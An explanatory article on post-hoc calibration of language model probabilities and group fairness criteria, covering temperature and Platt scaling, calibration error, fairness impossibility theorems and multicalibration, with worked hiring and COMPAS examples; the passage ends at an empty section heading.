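# Post-hoc probability calibration for reducing bias in language model outputs

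## What it means to calibrate a language model after training

Post-hoc probability calibration adjusts the probabilities that a trained language model gives to its possible answers, without retraining the model from scratch. Statisticians and engineers developed most of the methods to make a model's certainty trustworthy, so that a forecast of 80% comes true about 80% of the time. Fairness researchers have since used them to reduce unequal treatment of people by gender, ethnicity or other group membership. These aims only partly overlap, because a model can report its certainty accurately and still reject people from one group far more often than people from another. Researchers also use the term "calibration" for some adjustments that do not concern certainty.

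Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen job applications. *A Survey on Fairness in Large Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives résumé filtering as an example of biased automation, with systems that tend to steer men towards programming jobs and women towards homemaking.

### From logits to a decision

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it computes a number called a logit for each token that could come next. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. When a task allows only a few answers, researchers often apply softmax to the logits of those answers alone.

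The employer shows the model a job advertisement and an application and asks whether to interview the applicant. Suppose the model gives "Yes" a logit of 3.0 and "No" a logit of 0.8. With two options, softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, here 2.2, and gives "Yes" a probability, or score, of 0.90.

The decision also depends on how the employer uses that score. The applicant gets an interview if the employer takes the highest-scoring answer, but a rejection if the employer interviews only people who score above 0.95. If the software samples, drawing an answer at random in proportion to the probabilities, the applicant has a 90% chance of an interview, and identical applications can get different results.

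The score for "Yes" is easy to confuse with the model's confidence in its chosen answer. If a model answers "No" with 95% confidence, its score for "Yes" is 0.05. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) argue in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that language models' reputation for unreliable confidence comes partly from studies that didn't convert confidence in the chosen answer into a score for "Yes".

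### Three operations with one name

Confidence calibration matches a model's scores to outcomes. For example, among applicants who score 0.8, about 80% should turn out to be qualified. Checking this requires labelled examples, such as past applications with a recruiter's verdict on each, and the calibration can be no better than those labels. If the recruiter undervalued women, a model perfectly calibrated to the verdicts will undervalue women to the same degree.

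Label-prior correction, also called contextual calibration, adjusts a model's scores so that an input with no content gets a neutral split between the possible answers. Given an application that consists only of "N/A", a model might still give "Yes" a probability of 0.7 because of the prompt's wording or how often the word appears in its training text. The correction estimates this preference and divides it out of the scores for real applications. It needs no labeled examples, so it doesn't ensure that the new scores match applicants' actual qualifications.

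Output-frequency calibration adjusts a model so that some feature appears in its generated text at a chosen rate. If an employer asks the model for sample profiles of engineers and nine in ten describe men, calibration changes the model until that share reaches a target, such as one half or the share in labour statistics. No single profile is right or wrong, and the choice of target is a value judgement that cannot be derived from data.

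Success at one of these operations is weak evidence of success at the others. A model that favors neither answer on empty applications can still be badly overconfident about real ones, and a model with well-calibrated probabilities for "Yes" and "No" can still default to male engineers in the text it generates.

### Measuring the gap between scores and outcomes

In the formal definition that Wang (2023), in *Calibration in Deep Learning*, sets out, a model is perfectly calibrated if, among all inputs to which it gives an answer the probability p, that answer is correct with frequency p. Few applicants share exactly the same score, so researchers sort them into bins and compare averages. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE):

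ECE = sum over bins of (number in bin / total number) × |observed frequency − average score|

Take 200 applications whose true outcome the employer knows:

| Applications in bin | Average score | Qualified | Observed frequency | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.20 | 8 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| 60 | 0.60 | 30 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.00 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.13. The model is overconfident, and most of the error comes from the applicants it scores highest.

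A low ECE can coexist with a useless model. Of these 200 people 108 are qualified, so a model that gave everybody a score of 0.54 would have an ECE of zero and would tell the employer nothing. The measure is also blind to errors that cancel. Imagine a bin with an average score of 0.8, half women and half men, in which 90% of the women and 70% of the men are qualified. The bin as a whole comes out at 80% and adds nothing to the ECE, although the model understates the women and overstates the men. (Small samples distort the figure too, which matters most for small groups.)

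Fairness criteria define how to compare groups. Demographic parity holds when each group receives a given decision, here an interview, at the same rate. Equalized odds holds when the groups have the same false positive rate (unqualified people who get an interview) and the same true positive rate (qualified people who get one). Group calibration holds when scores match observed frequencies within each group. The three criteria generally cannot all hold when the share of qualified people, called the base rate, differs between groups.

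### Recalibration maps and what they can change

To improve confidence calibration after training, an engineer usually uses labelled examples to fit a recalibration map, which is a function that converts the model's original scores into new ones. The model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, do not change.

Temperature scaling divides every logit by one positive number T before softmax, giving the probabilities softmax(z/T), where z stands for the logits. A T above 1 pulls the probabilities closer together, and a T below 1 pushes them apart. The engineer picks the T that makes the correct labels on held-out examples as probable as possible. Platt scaling uses two parameters, a and b. For a yes-or-no question, it computes sigmoid(az+b), where z is now the difference between the two logits and sigmoid(x) = 1/(1+e^(−x)). With two answers, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with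 a = 1/T and b = 0.

Isotonic regression orders the examples by score and fits the step function that best matches the outcomes without ever decreasing. It assumes no formula, and it merges neighbouring examples wherever outcomes fall as scores rise. Beta calibration fits a smooth curve with three parameters to scores between 0 and 1. The curve can take more shapes than Platt scaling's, and it can leave scores unchanged if they are already well calibrated.

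With T = 2, the applicant's logit difference falls from 2.2 to 1.1 and the score from 0.90 to 0.75. "Yes" is still the top answer, as it would be at any temperature, because dividing all logits by the same positive number leaves the largest one largest. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the method therefore doesn't change accuracy. However, if the answer is sampled, the applicant now fails one time in four instead of one in ten, and a fixed threshold of 0.8 now rejects the applicant. A Platt map can also change the top answer. With a = 1 and b = −2.5, the score drops from 0.90 to 0.43, and "No" becomes the top answer. When there are two possible answers, label-prior correction also shifts the logit difference by a constant.

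Rankings are much harder to change. Applying the same increasing map to everyone preserves their order, so an employer who interviews the fifty highest scorers will interview the same fifty before and after. A common map can change how many women and men score above a fixed threshold, but it cannot put a woman ahead of a man who was ahead of her. Separate maps for each group can change the order. If one group's map lowers 0.70 to 0.60 and another's raises 0.66 to 0.71, two applicants change places. Such a method is group-aware, meaning that it requires each person's group when the decision is made.

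| Adjustment (two possible answers) | Highest-scoring answer | Decision at a fixed threshold | Ranking of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature for everybody | Never changes | Can change, except at 0.5 | Unchanged |
| One Platt map with a shift b | Can change | Can change | Unchanged if a is positive |
| One isotonic or beta map | Can change | Can change | Unchanged, but isotonic can create ties |
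| A separate map for each group | Can change | Can change | Can change between groups, not within them |

With three or more possible answers, such as "interview", "hold" and "reject", even using the same temperature for everyone can occasionally swap two applicants in the ranking, because the rescaled score for "interview" also depends on how the remaining probability is split between the other answers.

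Fitted maps reduce ECE on language models, but they sometimes make the scores less useful. Wang, Deng and Yang (2026), in *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, had models rate texts for qualities such as politeness, and counted a rating as correct if it was close enough to the human one. They then fitted all four maps on 1,000 labelled examples for each quality. For the confidence that Qwen2.5-7B stated in words, ECE averaged 0.441 before correction. Platt and beta scaling each reduced it to 0.033, isotonic regression to 0.039, and temperature scaling only to 0.172. But every map except temperature scaling tended to squeeze the scores into a narrow band around the overall rate of correct answers, close to the useless constant score described above.

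Wang and colleagues prefer temperature scaling for that reason, but their own results cast doubt on this preference. Platt scaling reached a Brier score (the average squared distance between score and outcome, where lower is better) of 0.215, compared with 0.251 for temperature scaling. Always predicting 0.5 would score 0.25. A more likely interpretation is that the stated confidence barely separated right ratings from wrong ones, and no calibration map can add information that the confidence score lacks.

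### What access each operation needs

Someone with a model's weights can read every logit and carry out all three operations. Other users depend on what the provider's interface returns. Token log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigned to particular tokens, are nearly as good as logits for confidence calibration, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits. Label-prior correction also needs log-probabilities, for both empty and real inputs. If the interface returns only text, a user can ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to state a confidence. Repeated samples are also enough to measure how often generated text shows a feature. Changing that rate inside the model requires the weights or a fine-tuning service. A user with neither can only rewrite prompts or select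 among outputs.

Commercial interfaces now give less access to log-probabilities than they used to. Hsiao (2026), in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 return them for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, while GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return at most five, and only in some configurations. Google offered log-probabilities with Gemini 2.5 Pro but withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom sampling temperature. Under the rules in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but only with reasoning switched off. For Chinese providers, *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) lists up to 20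 candidates per token for DeepSeek, possibly with restrictions on its reasoning models, and up to five for Alibaba's Qwen.

A newer kind of product hands over a score directly. In October 2026 OpenAI released its Decisions API, which OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) presents as a fast service for questions with bounded answers. One of its answer types is an estimate of the probability that a condition is true, as *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports. The programmer Simon Willison tried it on a photograph of two pelicans, and in Willison (2026), *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, the question whether the image contained any mammals came back with a probability of 0.0. An employer could obtain a score for each applicant this way and fit a recalibration map to it, after checking the scores against real outcomes. (An exact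 zero corresponds to no finite logit, so Platt scaling would need it nudged upwards first.)

Written reasoning complicates all of this. Many current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and by the time such a model reaches "Yes" or "No", the reasoning has usually announced the verdict. The probability of the final token is then close to 1 whatever the model's real uncertainty. For an application x and a piece of reasoning r, the score the employer wants is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

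P(Yes | x) = sum over r of P(r | x) × P(Yes | x, r)

The final token's probability gives only the last factor, for one reasoning text r. If seven in ten runs end in "Yes", each with a final-token probability of 0.99, then 0.7 is the better estimate of the probability of "Yes", and estimating it requires repeated runs. The guarantee about temperature also weakens, because raising the sampling temperature for the whole text changes the reasoning, which can change the most common answer.

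Stated confidence doesn't require repeated runs, but the evidence on its quality is mixed. Wang and colleagues found that its ECE ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across eight models. A measure built from token probabilities, which they could compute only for the four open models, had an ECE of 0.18 to 0.23. Hsiao reports much lower errors for stated confidence on tasks such as checking whether a summary is faithful to its source. A sentence in the prompt warning the model of its past overconfidence could lower them further, from 0.112 to 0.040 for GPT-4.1. The two studies' tasks and prompts differ too much for a direct comparison. Coarseness is harder to fix with a prompt. Across 25 pairings of a model with a data set, Sun and colleagues counted between one and 13 usable threshold levels in scores converted from stated confidence. Recalibrating the scores with an increasing function cannot add levels,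 so an employer using them may find no threshold that selects the desired number of people.

### Overconfidence after post-training

Developers first train a base model to predict text, then post-train it to follow instructions, using rewards and examples of good answers. Base models tend to be fairly well calibrated, and post-training makes them overconfident. The evidence comes from experiments on confidence calibration that used exam, trivia and mathematics questions, with no demographic groups in the data.

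Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after instruction tuning on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. After tuning, accuracy was 3.7 percentage points higher on average, and ECE was 0.131 higher. Putting the questions in the chat format that users normally see added another 0.027 to ECE. The increase varied widely between models. In chat format, ECE went from 0.057 to 0.109 for Llama 3.1 70B and from 0.062 to 0.421 for Gemma 3 4B. These figures cover the scores of all four options, whereas many studies, including that of Luo and colleagues, count only the top answer, so ECE values from different papers are seldom comparable. The models' confidence in an answer was also 16 to 27 points higher on average, depending on how the researchers asked, when the prompt presented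 the answer as the model's own than when the same answer came from the user.

The most damaging errors are wrong answers given with such high confidence that no threshold catches them. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) put 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and post-trained models and counted wrong answers with a confidence score of 0.95 or more. There were 10 to 35 times as many after post-training, with the count for Qwen3-8B rising from 50 to 1,768. A separate comparison in the same paper gives 92 and 924 for that model, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its exact size. Accuracy also fell in this set-up, though not on MMLU, and that drop accounts for part of the worse calibration. Repeated sampling reproduced the same false answer in 68% of these confident errors, so an employer who relied on agreement between runs to flag doubtful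 cases would miss most of them.

Rewarding a model for correct answers also pushes it toward overconfidence. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raised Qwen3-8B's average confidence on a mathematics competition from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) attributes this overconfidence to rewarding correctness alone, which gives a model no reason to report doubt, so developers have to train for calibration separately. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks encourage guessing because they score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer.

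Scaling by a single temperature removes much of this excess. Luo and colleagues fitted a temperature on labelled multiple-choice questions and cut the ECE of the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B from 0.108 to 0.015, and that of Qwen2.5-14B from 0.167 to 0.023. They also found a way to choose the temperature without labels, using the base model as the reference, which reached 0.029 and 0.024. Their comparison of the models' internal layers suggests why such a simple correction works so well. When the base and post-trained versions give the same answer, they compute it in nearly the same steps, and post-training has mainly inflated the final score. When their answers differ, the computation diverges partway through, and a temperature can lower the model's confidence in the new answer but cannot restore the base model's answer.

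## Proofs about calibration across demographic groups

Group calibration rules out errors that cancel in a model's overall ECE, such as scores that are too low for women and too high for men. Most of what researchers know about its consequences comes from proofs, which apply to any score between 0 and 1, whether a language model, a statistical formula or a person produced it. The accompanying experiments mostly use tabular data on defendants, borrowers and workers, and none involves a language model. Unless otherwise noted, the methods adjust scores or decisions after training, without changing the model's weights.

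### The definition and the average-score identity

Write Y = 1 for a qualified applicant and Y = 0 for an unqualified one, S for the applicant's score and A for the applicant's group. The score is group-calibrated if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = s

for every group a and every score s that occurs in it. Among women who score 0.7, 70% are qualified, and the same holds for men who score 0.7.

Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, build on a consequence that takes only a few lines to derive. A group's average score is the sum of each score times the share of the group that receives it. Under group calibration, each score s equals the share of qualified people at that score, so one can replace the other:

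average score in group a = sum over s of P(S = s | A = a) × s

= sum over s of P(S = s | A = a) × P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a)

= P(Y = 1 | A = a)

The last line is the group's base rate. If 30% of the women and 50% of the men in a pool are qualified, a group-calibrated model must give the women an average score of 0.30 and the men 0.50. Matching the base rate does not guarantee calibration, however. If everyone in a group has a true probability of 0.5 and a model gives half of them a score of 1 and the other half 0, the average is correct even though every score is wrong.

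The main argument for group calibration is that it makes a score mean the same thing for every group. Suppose that, among applicants who scored 0.7, 80% of the women but 60% of the men were qualified. An employer who noticed would have good reason to interpret scores differently by gender. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) points to this incentive, which worries people most in settings such as courts, where a judge might adjust a risk score for the defendant's race.

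Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses a slightly weaker definition that is long established in educational and psychological testing. It requires people with the same score to be equally likely to have the outcome in both groups, but that likelihood need not equal the score. If a score meets this condition, a single recalibration map for everybody can make it fully group-calibrated. Otherwise, each group usually needs its own map.

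### Why equal error rates conflict with group calibration

The proofs grew out of a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending for American courts. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed the tool, and several academics answered that a given score corresponded to about the same rate of reoffending in both groups, and both findings were correct.

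Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can satisfy group calibration and two balance conditions together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. The first balance condition requires people with the outcome to have the same average score in each group, and the second requires the same for people without the outcome.

The average-score identity gives a short proof. In a group with base rate p, let x be the average score of qualified people and y that of unqualified people. The group's overall average is px + (1 − p)y, and group calibration sets this equal to p, so

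y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x)

Let p be a group's base rate, x the average score of its qualified members, and y the average score of its unqualified members. Calibration requires y = (1 − x)p/(1 − p), and balance requires x and y to be the same in both groups. When the base rates differ, a score can meet these requirements only if x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if x is 0.7 in both groups, calibration makes y 0.13 in a group with a base rate of 0.3 and 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 0.5. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly satisfy calibration and both balance conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

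Chouldechova proved a matching result for yes-or-no decisions. It concerns the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of selected people who are qualified, and the false negative rate (FNR), which is the share of qualified people who are rejected. For example, an employer's decisions might have a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 applicants.

| | Base rate 0.3 | Base rate 0.5 |
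|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 300 | 500 |
| Qualified applicants interviewed | 210 | 350 |
| All applicants interviewed | 300 | 500 |
| Unqualified applicants interviewed | 90 | 150 |
| All unqualified applicants | 700 | 500 |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The same counting with letters in place of numbers gives her identity:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates p, their false positive rates must differ. The group with the higher base rate gets more false positives, which benefit it in hiring but harm it in court.

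Different base rates explain most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in the COMPAS data. Among the 6,150 defendants Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so the factor p/(1 − p) is 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. Even if PPV and FNR had been identical across the groups, the false positive rate would have been about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Chouldechova found the imbalance at every cutoff she examined.

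The mathematics does not determine whether to choose calibration or balance. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, defend calibration with an example of two cities. A forecaster gives every day an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in the other, and it then rains on 80% and 20% of days respectively. Nobody could have made a better forecast, yet it violates balance because sunny days in the wet city had a much higher forecast chance of rain than sunny days in the dry one. Equal error rates compare people by an outcome that nobody could know when the decision was made. Baer, Gilbert and Wells (2019), in *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models*, go further and call equalized odds misleading as a general criterion.

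Defenders of balance can reply that a defendant who would not have reoffended did nothing to deserve a higher score than a similar person in another group. This reply is strongest when past injustice caused the difference in base rates. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that some situations call for deliberate correction, such as low salaries caused by historical discrimination. They contrast this with Tay-Sachs disease, a genetic disorder more common among Ashkenazi Jews. Lowering the predicted risk for Ashkenazi Jews to equalize false positives would help nobody.

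### How much of each criterion can survive

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) proves that a model calibrated within each group can equalize one error measure across groups, but not two. It also gives a post-hoc, group-aware method for equalizing one while preserving calibration. The method picks people at random from the group for which the model makes fewer errors and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The new scores are still calibrated because the people are picked at random. If the group's base rate is 0.3, about 30% of those who receive a score of 0.3 have the positive outcome.

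Suppose the model is better than in the earlier example for the group with a base rate of 0.5, so that its qualified members average 0.80 and its unqualified members 0.20. In the group with a base rate of 0.3, the averages are 0.70 and 0.13. To raise that 0.13 to match the first group's 0.20, the method must overwrite 42% of the second group's scores with 0.30. This also lowers the average for the second group's qualified members from 0.70 to 0.53, which widens the gap between the two groups' qualified members from 0.10 to 0.27.

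Pleiss and colleagues proved that if nobody can improve the model for the group with more errors, no other calibrated method that meets the chosen condition has lower error costs than theirs. They still call their method unsatisfactory, since few people would accept a court or hospital deciding at random whether to look at their record. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates.

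Gultchin, Giffard-Roisin and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Impossibility*, are more hopeful about satisfying fairness criteria approximately. They proved that if error rates and predictive values are both nearly equal across groups whose base rates clearly differ, the classifier must be nearly always right or nearly always wrong. The converse is more useful and needs little proof. If all these rates are above 0.95 in every group, no two groups can differ by more than 0.05 on any of them. Better accuracy therefore shrinks both kinds of gap. They also trained models to reduce whichever violation was larger, which changes the models' weights, and reported better compromises than existing methods on four data sets.

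Demographic parity fits no better with calibration. If scores have the same distribution in both groups, their averages are equal, and the average-score identity then forces the base rates to be equal too. (Adversarial debiasing meets the same obstacle when it removes every trace of the group from a model's scores.) Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, recover this conflict and the older ones from a single framework. They also put a price on combining demographic parity with equalized odds. For yes-or-no decisions, add the gap in selection rates to the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates. The sum is at least

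difference in base rates × (true positive rate − false positive rate)

where the rates in the second factor can be those of either group. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2, the unavoidable total is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. Useless decisions cost nothing, because their true and false positive rates are equal.

Under the broader theorem in the paper's title, no finite checklist of criteria can certify that a model is fair. In the proof, the difference between two groups' data is an arrow in a space with infinitely many dimensions, and each criterion is a direction in that space. A criterion holds when the arrow has no component in its direction. A finite list always leaves some directions unchecked, so the groups can meet every criterion on the list and still differ. Some other criterion then fails, even if the base rates are equal.

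How alarming this is depends on what counts as unfair. The proof constructs the failed criterion from a difference between the groups' data, and any difference is enough, even one in the hobbies that applicants list, which few people would call an injustice. The theorem does show that passing five fairness tests doesn't guarantee that a model will pass a sixth, and Matsui Smola and Smola conclude that criteria should suit the people a system affects.

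### Calibrated scores with equal-error decisions

Kleinberg and colleagues' impossibility proof applies both calibration and equal error rates to the score, and Chouldechova's applies both to the decision. *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2021) instead requires calibration of the score and equal error rates of the decision, with one cutoff for everybody. Both criteria can then hold even when base rates differ.

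Suppose an employer's decision rule has a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, so it satisfies equalized odds. In a group with a base rate of 0.5, 78% of the people it selects are qualified, as are 27% of those it rejects. In a group with a base rate of 0.3, the shares are 60% and 14%. Now replace each person's original score with the share for their group and decision. The new scores, 0.78 and 0.27 in one group and 0.60 and 0.14 in the other, are calibrated by construction. If the employer applies a cutoff of 0.5 to everyone, these scores reproduce the original equal-error decisions exactly.

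Reich and Vijaykumar proved that this method works if and only if the cutoff falls between the two scores in every group. In this example, it fails at a cutoff of 0.65 because the people the rule selects in the second group score only 0.60. The condition is harder to meet when the cutoff is very high or very low, and easier to meet with more informative data, because a more accurate rule pushes the two scores further apart.

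The full algorithm keeps more detail than two scores per group would. It starts from the best available prediction and searches for the most accurate calibrated score that leads to decisions with equal error rates across groups. On COMPAS, it removed the difference in error rates while preserving calibration. In a lending example, it produced higher profit and more loans to creditworthy people than leaving out sensitive features.

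These results are consistent with the earlier theorems. In the worked example, the predictive values differ between groups (0.78 and 0.60), as Chouldechova's identity implies, and so do the average scores of qualified people. The same cutoff applies to every group, but computing the scores requires knowing each person's group. The scores are also less accurate than the data would have allowed.

Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) argue in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that people believe calibration rules out equal error rates altogether because they overlook this distinction. They propose judging a score in each group by its calibration and by how well it ranks qualified people (those with the outcome) above unqualified ones. Ranking is usually measured by the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen qualified person scores higher than a randomly chosen unqualified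 one. Calibration and ranking ability are independent, and both can be equal across groups with different base rates. Even then, when places are scarce, selecting people by score can give a group a share of the places far above or below its share of the qualified people.

Applying a cutoff to calibrated scores can also make decisions more reliable for one group than for another. Suppose everyone above the cutoff scores 0.9 in one group and 0.6 in the other. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, a positive decision is right 90% of the time for the first group and 60% for the second. Benger and Ligett devised an exact correction that equalizes the positive predictive value (PPV) and the false omission rate, which is the share of rejected people who were qualified. It needs only group-calibrated scores and each person's group.

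Their method first finds the pairs of PPV and false omission rate that each group can reach. For a given number of people selected, a plain cutoff gives the highest PPV and the lowest false omission rate. Making some decisions at random moves both values towards the group's base rate, so each group's reachable pairs form a region. The algorithm then searches the edge of the regions' overlap for the pair with the lowest loss. Reaching that pair usually requires some random decisions in at least one group.

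On American FICO credit scores, the most accurate decisions had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.91 for white borrowers and 0.79 for Black borrowers, with false omission rates of 0.20 and 0.13, respectively. The correction gave both groups a PPV of 0.91 and a false omission rate of 0.23, and accuracy fell from 88.2% to 86.8%. In a test on Californian census data, with scores calibrated separately for men and women, the remaining gaps were below half a percentage point and accuracy fell by 0.2 points.

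The credit result looks less attractive in terms of who gets a loan. A group's base rate equals the share approved times the PPV plus the share rejected times the false omission rate. Putting the reported figures into that equation shows that approvals of Black borrowers must have fallen by about 15 percentage points or more, and those of white borrowers by no more than about four. Equal predictive values made an approval equally reliable for both groups, mostly by refusing more Black applicants. (With several groups the regions may not overlap at all, and then no exact correction exists.)

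### Biased labels and ignored information

All the criteria so far use only outcomes, group membership, and scores or decisions. Baer and colleagues call such criteria oblivious because they don't depend on what information a model used or how it used it. Group calibration therefore misses two important kinds of unfairness.

Group calibration, like any confidence calibration, treats the outcome labels as correct. Suppose half of the women who apply are qualified, but the recruiter whose verdicts serve as labels recognized only four in five of the qualified women, with the errors spread evenly. The recorded base rate is 0.40, so the average-score identity forces a group-calibrated model to give women an average score of 0.40 instead of 0.50. A woman with a 60% chance of being qualified gets a score of 0.48 and fails a cutoff of 0.5. An audit against the same labels would show no error, and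 more verdicts from that recruiter would only make the estimate of the wrong rate more precise. Recidivism tools carry a similar risk because their labels usually record arrests. If police arrest one group more readily for the same conduct, that group's scores will be too high but still look calibrated.

Ignoring information can do as much harm even when every label is correct. Suppose half the people in a group have a true probability of 0.2 and half have 0.6, and their applications show who is who. A model that gives everyone 0.4 is perfectly calibrated for the group, but with a cutoff of 0.5 it rejects them all, including the half whose true probability is above the cutoff. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues describe how a lender could do this unintentionally. If few people in a poor community repay their loans, a learning algorithm that maximizes profit may concentrate on other customers and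 give the whole community one low score.

### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration, which addresses ignored information by requiring approximate calibration in a large collection of groups that may overlap. In the last example, adding the stronger half to the collection rules out a score of 0.4 for that half. The collection could contain every group defined by a combination of four attributes, such as women over 50 with a degree and a career break. Ten yes-or-no attributes yield 3,360 such groups. Scores are α-multicalibrated if, in each group, after setting aside at most a fraction α of the members, the average true probability at each score level is within α of the score.

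The algorithm can start from a score of 0.5 for everyone, or post-hoc from an existing model's scores:

1. Divide the scale from 0 to 1 into narrow ranges of width λ.
2. For each group and each range, compare the average score of the group's members in that range with the share of them who have the outcome. Skip combinations that contain too few people.
3. Where the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in that combination, keeping scores between 0 and 1.
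4. Repeat until no combination fails, then give everyone in the same range that range's average score.

In the example, the stronger half have an average score of 0.4 but a true rate of 0.6, so the algorithm adds 0.2 to their scores. It then subtracts 0.2 from the scores of the rest. Unlike a single recalibration map applied to everyone, these shifts can change people's relative ranking.

Because groups overlap, fixing one can upset another that was already right, and it is not obvious that the process ever ends. The proof tracks the total squared distance between scores and true probabilities. Suppose the n people in some combination have scores x that fall short of their true probabilities p by d on average. Adding d to each score changes the total by

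sum of (p − x)² − sum of (p − x − d)² = 2d × nd − nd² = nd²

so every shift reduces the squared error by nd². Cutting off scores below 0 or above 1 can only help, since true probabilities lie between those limits. A total that falls by a minimum amount each time and cannot go below zero allows only a limited number of shifts. With N people, and no group smaller than a fraction γ of them, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that each shift removes at least α³λγN/16, even when the algorithm has only estimates of the true rates. The total starts at N or less, so there are at most 16/(α³λγ) shifts. This is a worst case, and a generous one: with α, λ and γ all at 0.1, it permits 1.6 million.

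By the same argument, multicalibration need not reduce accuracy. Any existing model has a multicalibrated version whose average squared error is higher by less than 6α, and if the procedure changes the scores a lot, the error falls. This guarantee is useful only for small α, because at α = 0.1 it allows an increase of nearly 0.6, while a constant score of 0.5 never has a squared error above 0.25.

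The number of labelled examples needed grows in proportion to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

The same sample can be used to check many groups, so the required sample size depends only on the logarithm of their number. Going from two groups to 3,360 raises that logarithmic factor about twelvefold. Greater precision requires far more data, since halving α multiplies the required sample size by 45. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 2.8. Reusing the same examples risks overfitting, because each shift changes which combinations the algorithm checks next. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this risk with techniques from differential privacy, which add noise to the answers to limit how much information about the particular sample reaches the algorithm.

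The algorithm has to check every group, so its running time grows in proportion to the number of groups. A faster method exists when the collection of groups has a convenient structure, but finding one in general is provably as hard as a learning problem that computer scientists consider intractable.

Multicalibration shares the other limits of group calibration. Its scores still average to each group's base rate, so it can't equalize error rates either, and scores can meet its requirements in every subgroup of women even when the labels undervalue women. It also can't detect the error if the data contain no attribute that separates the stronger half from the weaker half. Researchers have since tested the method on language models, where someone must therefore decide which attributes of a text or its author define the groups.

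Ordinary training might sometimes make post-hoc calibration unnecessary. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that, for all but a limited number of network sizes, a network with the lowest possible squared error for its size is multicalibrated for every group that a sufficiently smaller network can identify. If it weren't, attaching the smaller network as a correction would reduce the error noticeably, and the error cannot keep falling noticeably as networks grow. They warn that this doesn't mean fairness requires no extra work, because the theorem doesn't show that practical training methods find such a network. The theorem also gives little reason to expect multicalibration in models that developers post-train with rewards for correct answers, since that training does not minimize squared error or a similar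 measure.

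## Audits of how reliable model confidence is for different groups

Błasiok and colleagues' theorem leaves open how well the scores of real language models match outcomes in each group, so researchers have measured it. Their audits concern confidence calibration and change neither a model's weights nor its scores. (Other researchers measured calibration by gender in pronoun questions, or by the identity a comment mentions in toxicity classifiers, while testing corrections.)

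Some audits keep a question fixed and change only an identity cue, such as a sentence about a patient's sexual orientation. The question's difficulty and right answer stay the same, so a consistent difference in the model's accuracy or confidence comes from the added words. Other audits compare real groups, such as Black and white survey respondents. These measure what members of those groups would experience, but a gap between groups does not prove that the model reacted to identity, because their base rates may differ and one group's cases may be harder to predict.

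### Census records turned into questions

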